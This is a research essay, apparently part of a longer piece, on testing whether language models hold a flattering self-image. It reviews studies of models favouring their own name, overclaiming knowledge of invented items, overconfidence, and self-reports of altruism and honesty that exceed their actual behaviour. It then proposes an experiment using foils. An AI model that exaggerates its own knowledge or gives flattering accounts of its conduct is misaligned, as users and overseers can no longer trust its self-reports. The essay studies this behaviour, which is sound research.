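We can test for a flattering self-image if we define it as a model's tendency to systematically describe itself more favourably than it describes others in the same position. This definition doesn't require the model to be conscious or believe anything. A model that rates its own knowledge of cholarine as 4, and that of every similar chatbot as 4, is wrong about chemistry but hasn't flattered itself.

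The table compares what we'd expect from such a model and from one that is only hallucinating, either because it doesn't detect that the name is unfamiliar or because it accepts the question's assumption that the item exists.

| Test | Flattering self-image | Hallucination only | Have researchers tried it on models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward looking knowledgeable | Claims about itself rise | Little change | Not with foils |
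| Warn that some items are fake | Claims fall if the model is performing for an audience | Claims fall too | Yes, with invented medical details |
| Ask about another model as well | Higher ratings for itself | Equal ratings | Only with other kinds of self-description |
| Compare prestigious and ordinary fields | More claims in prestigious fields | No difference if the names look equally familiar | No |
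| Compare with other measures of self-enhancement | Models that overclaim also flatter themselves elsewhere | No link, unless the other measure also depends on knowledge | No |
| Vary how familiar the names look | Some claims remain however strange the name | Claims follow familiarity | Partly |

### Do models rate themselves above others?

The best evidence that models favour themselves comes from Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave chatbots two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of words like "love", "smart", "hate" and "dumb", and asked them to put one name after each word. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all tended to put their own name after the good words and the rival's after the bad ones. Across the six pairings, they did this for 87% to 98% of the words.

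The effect disappeared when Lehr and colleagues used GPT-4o through its API, the connection that programmers use. Its answers favoured GPT only 51% to 53% of the time, about chance. The public website apparently gives the model hidden instructions that begin by identifying it as ChatGPT, and the API doesn't. When the researchers added a line telling the API models what they were, the preference returned, at about 90% to 99%.

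When they then told GPT-4o that it was Gemini or Claude, it favoured GPT less than 1% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash also reversed its preference when told it was Claude, but showed no clear preference when told it was ChatGPT. The pattern held even when the comparison involved "Kingo", a model that doesn't exist.

By our definition, this is a favourable tilt towards oneself, as long as "oneself" means whichever identity the prompt assigns. It is hard to call this a lasting trait of GPT-4o, since one sentence reversed it. Some of the effect could also come simply from that sentence putting one name in the prompt and not the other.

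The percentages may overstate the preference. The task forces a choice for every word, so a very slight but consistent preference can produce a lopsided score. When the models instead rated job candidates and software, they favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests, but often by a small margin. GPT-4o, told that it was ChatGPT, gave security software an average rating of 5.74 if the software ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini.

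None of these experiments asked models what they know. *Strangers to Themselves* comes closer to the comparison we need, because it asked 12 models the same questions about "you" and about "capable AI agents in general". In six of its nine evaluations, a higher rate meant more harmful behaviour, such as lying under pressure. In those six, the models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than the rates they predicted for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the models could see the exact test questions.

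A habit of giving themselves low numbers can't explain this, because models predicted higher scores for themselves than for other agents on exam questions, where a high score is good. But the researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating. Most of the evidence also concerns good behaviour, as does GPT-3.5's high impression management score. Developers train models not to lie or misuse tools, and a model could learn to deny such behaviour without learning to exaggerate its knowledge.

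A simple extension of this design would be to ask a model to rate another model's familiarity with foils. Foils suit this comparison well because the correct rating is 0 for every model, so no real difference in knowledge could justify a model rating itself higher.

A typical person would be a worse comparison than another model with similar training. A model that mistakes cholarine for a real but obscure chemical could sensibly conclude that it knows more about the chemical than most people do, but it would have less reason to think it knows more than a similarly trained model.

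### Rewards for seeming knowledgeable

People overclaim more when they want to impress someone, as the scholarship experiment showed. Nobody seems to have used foils to test whether models do the same, though researchers have often rewarded models for correct answers and penalised them for wrong ones. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) has a useful design for such a test, since only the size of the penalty changes between prompts.

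Penalizing errors doesn't test for self-presentation, because a model that abstains more as the penalty rises may just be calculating its expected score. To test for that, the prompt would have to reward answers for the impression they make, whether or not they are correct.

Models don't always respond to stated rewards as expected. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews experiments in which leading models abstained more as the penalty grew, but not in the way a reward-maximising model would have. It also cites Kim and Jung, who found that telling a model to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. If instructions also matter more than the chance to make a good impression, a prompt like "Show us how much you know" could lead a model to claim more knowledge because it treats the prompt as an instruction, even if it gains nothing from impressing us.

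A prompt's wording can also determine whether an incentive appears to work. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers told models how confident they had to be before answering. A prompt that worked on GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time when the prompt demanded complete certainty. Someone who had tried only the first prompt might have concluded that Gemma ignores such instructions.

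Pressure from a user can even make a model abstain more often, the opposite of what we'd predict. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models that answer using search results. When the evidence was neutral and a user insisted on a claim, abstention rose by 41 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss and by 21 for Qwen3.5. The researchers point out that the insisting user also asked for confirmation, and a model that can't confirm a claim may say so. Since the insistence and the request came together, we can't tell from this experiment which one raised abstention.

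### Why a successful warning doesn't show motive

The warning test is the one researchers have come closest to running with foils. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, sign or disease, and counted how often a model elaborated on the invented detail. In a second condition, they added a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

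The warning lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to choose their most likely words, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, made no significant difference, so the false claims don't seem to be mainly due to chance.

As with the warned students, a drop in claims doesn't show that the models had been bluffing, because a model that only maximizes accuracy can also claim less after a warning. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 and answers as if 90% of the items are real. It makes the fewest mistakes by claiming anything even slightly familiar, which means 98% of the real items and 54% of the foils. If a warning lowers the assumed share of real items to 50%, the best rates become 84% and 16%. Changing only that assumption produces a bigger drop than GPT-4o's.

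A warning also changes what the user seems to want. Someone who pastes in a patient's notes normally expects the model to accept them, and would be irritated by a chatbot that questioned every unfamiliar test. The warning shows that objections are welcome, so we expect it to reduce overclaiming in a model that goes along with questions, whether or not that model has a flattering self-image.

A follow-up study, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the result depends on the prompt. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on an invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a mitigating prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to about 8%, compared with 23% for GPT-4o in the first study. If the two studies are comparable, GPT-5 overclaims more than GPT-4o without a mitigating prompt and less with one, so these rates are a poor basis for saying which model has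 the more flattering self-image.

Researchers could test whether warning a model that some items don't exist lowers its ratings of its own knowledge more than its ratings of a similar model's knowledge. If the model rates itself higher without the warning, and the warning closes that gap, the gap was probably sensitive to the risk of exposure. If both ratings fall by the same amount, the warning has probably just made the model doubt the items.

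### What happens when the model plays an expert

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested how an assigned character affects self-ratings. The researchers showed Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o sets of ten science questions and asked them to estimate how many they could answer correctly. The models also made these estimates, and answered the questions, while playing an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person.

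All three gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, but their actual science scores hardly changed. A model playing a chemist would probably also claim to know more foils than one playing a first-year student, though Xu and colleagues didn't use any foils.

Two of the models also gave lower estimates when playing a random person than when answering as themselves. This resembles the human tendency to think oneself better than average, but it isn't a fair test of it, because the researchers compared the estimates with the model's own score in that role. A random person would probably do much worse than GPT-4o on these questions, so the model might have estimated a person's score well but failed to answer the questions like one.

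A persona experiment with foils would need a control for the change in wording. *HACK* (2025) induces hallucinations with personas and also with prompts that contain deliberate typing errors. If an expert persona and a misspelt prompt increased false claims by the same amount, we couldn't attribute the increase to the persona. One solution is to check whether the increase is confined to the persona's field. If the persona is the cause, a model playing a chemist should claim to know more invented chemicals, but not more invented legal terms.

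Even then, we would mainly learn how much the claims change with the role. A chatbot always answers in some role, so we wouldn't know which role shows its "real" level of overclaiming.

### Prestigious fields and plausible names

A respondent who wants to look clever gains more from knowing a term in particle physics than from knowing one in upholstery. No one seems to have tested whether models claim more foils in prestigious fields. The benchmarks report different rates for different subjects, but the foils also differ between subjects. Physics also takes up far more of the internet than upholstery, so an invented physics term may look more familiar to a model.

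The evidence is better on how much the foils themselves matter. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for help with programming tasks, some of which involved software packages that don't exist. The models made up details for 94% of the prompts about invented JavaScript packages and 87% of those about invented Rust packages. Ten of the twelve JavaScript prompts fooled at least 16 of the 17 models.

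Nearly all of the 17 models failed on the same plausible names, and the choice of prompt explained 34% of the variance in the results. If false claims depended mainly on a model's self-image, we'd expect models to differ more on the same foil. All 17 could still share a self-image that raises every model's claims, but most of what the benchmark measures here depends on the question. A user who asks for code that uses a package also presupposes that the package exists, so we can't tell whether the models failed because the names were plausible or because they went along with the request.

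Familiar material can also inflate what models say about their abilities. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) asked four models whether they could do science and technology tasks, then changed each task slightly and asked again. Even the best models changed their answer more than 45% of the time. A model with a stable, high opinion of its own ability should give the same answer after a small change to the task. The researchers conclude that the models were overestimating themselves because they had memorised solutions to similar problems.

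To show that self-image contributes to overclaiming, a study has to measure how familiar each name looks to the model and find a bias toward flattering claims that familiarity doesn't explain. The recognition signals inside some models could help measure familiarity, but researchers can also use the probability that the model assigns to the name in ordinary text.

### Which measure should overclaiming agree with?

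Psychologists tested the OCQ by comparing its scores with measures of narcissism and inflated self-ratings. Several measures of inflated self-ratings now exist for language models, but no one seems to have given the same models a foil test to see whether the results agree.

Most of these measures concern confidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that five models overestimated the probability that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. People who were about as accurate as the more advanced models were much less overconfident. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, written for Carnegie Mellon University, describes another study, in which Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings. It identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right.

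However, a model with no flattering self-image could accept foils and overrate its exam results because it can't tell what it doesn't know. A correlation between overconfidence and overclaiming would therefore fit either explanation.

A model's measured confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 difficult factual questions and state its confidence in each answer, its average confidence was 87% and it got 31% right. When they asked it to estimate its score without answering, it predicted 25%, and it got 36% right when it answered separately. GPT-4o was overconfident by the first measure and underconfident by the second, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing the foil results could pick whichever gave the desired relationship between overconfidence and overclaiming.

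A better measure of self-enhancement would not depend on factual knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared how altruistic 24 models said they were with how they behaved when they had to choose. Their self-reports averaged 77.5% and their behaviour 65.6%. If the models that exaggerated their altruism most also claimed the most foils, ignorance of chemistry couldn't easily explain the correlation. But establishing it would require many more models than anyone has tested.

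### Models as respondents

The 137 students in Study 1 of the 2003 paper shared a university and a subject, but each had learned things and formed a self-opinion separately. Language models are few, and many are closely related. Developers build several from the same pretrained model, train them on overlapping internet text, and sometimes train one on another's answers.

Suppose that 24 models come from six developers, four from each, and that scores within a developer's family correlate at .6. The 24 models would then estimate an average about as precisely as nine independent models (24 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) ≈ 8.6). The altruism study treats its 24 models as independent and gives a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 17 percentage points for the average exaggeration. Under my assumptions, that interval would widen to about 3 to 21 points. The exaggeration would probably still be real, but its size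 would be much less certain.

Estimating a correlation takes even more respondents than estimating an average. With 12 independent models, a correlation has to reach about .58 to be statistically significant, while .17 is enough with 137 students. A researcher would need about 62 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation of .35 that Paulhus and colleagues found between narcissism and bias. For a correlation of .1, which is closer to what later studies of people suggest, the researcher would need nearly 800.

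*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) shows how uncertain such results can be. It measured how often 12 models made unsupported guesses about users and compared this with the models' self-reports. The correlation was −.60, which would mean that models with more favorable self-reports tended to make more unsupported guesses. The p-value was .044, but the confidence interval ran from −.90 to +.06, so the study is compatible with a very strong relationship or none. The researchers call the result exploratory.

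Running each of the 12 models a thousand times gives a very precise score for each one, but the sample is still 12 models, just as giving one student the questionnaire every day would still leave a sample of one student. If a researcher entered the 12,000 runs into a correlation as if they were 12,000 respondents, almost any accidental difference between the models would look significant.

One model could also play 137 different people. Its answers would vary, but they would reflect what the model has learned about how such people talk. In the persona experiment, the model rated itself differently as an "expert" and as a "layman", although its knowledge was the same in both roles. A correlation between narcissism and overclaiming across the 137 characters might therefore show only that the model associates the two.

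It's more practical to run an experiment on one model. The researcher randomly varies the question and compares the model's answers about many foils. The sample size is the number of foils, and the conclusion applies to that model and to foils of that type. Repeating the experiment on a few unrelated models would show whether the effect is specific to one model.

### A study that someone could run

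An experiment could start with 300 new foils, each matched to a rare real item of the same kind. Half of the pairs would come from prestigious fields, such as particle physics, neurosurgery and constitutional law, and half from upholstery, beekeeping and plumbing. People would rate the prestige of each field beforehand. To control for familiarity, the model should assign about the same probability to both names in a pair, and the two sets of fields should be matched in the same way.

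Tests need real items as well as invented ones because a smaller difference between their ratings could mean either that the model accepts invented items more readily or that it has become less confident about real ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 96 entities, with invented ones matched to real ones, and measured how strongly a model favoured "real" over "fictional" for each. After one kind of training on documents that confidently described nonexistent things, the average difference between real and invented entities fell from 0.938 to 0.620. The model's confidence in real things stayed high, so the training had made it more willing to accept invented ones.

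The researchers would test two versions of an open model, one from before and one from after refusal training that teaches it to admit ignorance. The training questions must not include any test items or invite the model to talk about its abilities. Each version would rate every item from 0 to 6 in a new conversation with no web search. It would rate its own familiarity with the item, that of another assistant with similar training and test scores, and that of a typical well-read adult.

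The researchers would test two levels of incentive. In the neutral condition, they would tell the model that the ratings will help to check a list of items. In the other, they would add that a university will choose the assistant with the broadest knowledge. They would not mention in either condition that some items are fake, or tell the model to exaggerate. They would write five wordings of each prompt in advance.

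Combining 600 items with three subjects, two incentives, two versions of the model and five wordings gives 36,000 short conversations, which researchers can easily run on a small open model. They can also use the model's probabilities for each number from 0 to 6 to calculate an average rating, which avoids most of the need for repeated runs.

The most important result would be the gap between the model's ratings for itself and for the other assistant on the 300 foils. If this gap varies between foils with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the study can measure its average to within about 0.17 points. These made-up averages show how three explanations would differ:

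| Explanation | Itself, neutral | Other assistant, neutral | Itself, rewarded | Other assistant, rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering self-image | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Unrecognised foils | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Going along with the prompt | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the first row, the model rates itself higher from the start, and the reward raises only its own rating. In the second, it mistakes some foils for real items and predicts that a similar assistant would know them too. In the third, it treats the mention of broad knowledge as a request for high ratings and gives them to everyone.

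The third pattern might be less clear in practice, because a compliant model could work out that only its own ratings count towards the university's choice. A rise in self-ratings under the reward is therefore weaker evidence of a flattering self-image than a gap in the neutral condition, where there is nothing to win. A gap that appears only with the reward would show that the model can present itself favourably to an audience, but it wouldn't explain the model's everyday false claims. If the gap in the neutral condition comes from a flattering self-image, it should also be wider in the prestigious fields.

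Comparing the two versions of the model would show what refusal training changed. If the ratings of foils fall equally for the model and the other assistant, the ratings of rare real items will show whether the model has become better at recognizing items or more cautious. Neither explanation requires a self-image. But if the model lowers only the ratings it gives itself, and still gives the other assistant a 2 for cholarine, the training has changed how it describes itself more than what it takes to be real.

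A result of no gap would be convincing only if the experiment could have found one. If the model rates nearly every foil 0, no gap can appear, so the researchers should first run a pilot and replace foils that are too easy. They should also check that the model responds to incentives. They could do this by asking a separate set of ordinary questions with the 100-point penalty for errors that *Honesty over Accuracy* included in its prompts to 11 leading models. A model that answers just as often with this penalty as without it probably wouldn't react to the university's choice either.

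Developers may also have trained the model to talk modestly about itself. It could then rate itself below the other assistant on both foils and real items, and this modesty could hide an equally large bias in its own favor. To check for this, the researchers could use Lehr and colleagues' method and tell the model that it is the other assistant. If the lower ratings move to whichever name the prompt assigns, they come from how the model talks about the assistant it is told it is. If they stay with the original name, the model has probably learned something about that assistant, such as a reputation for knowing less.
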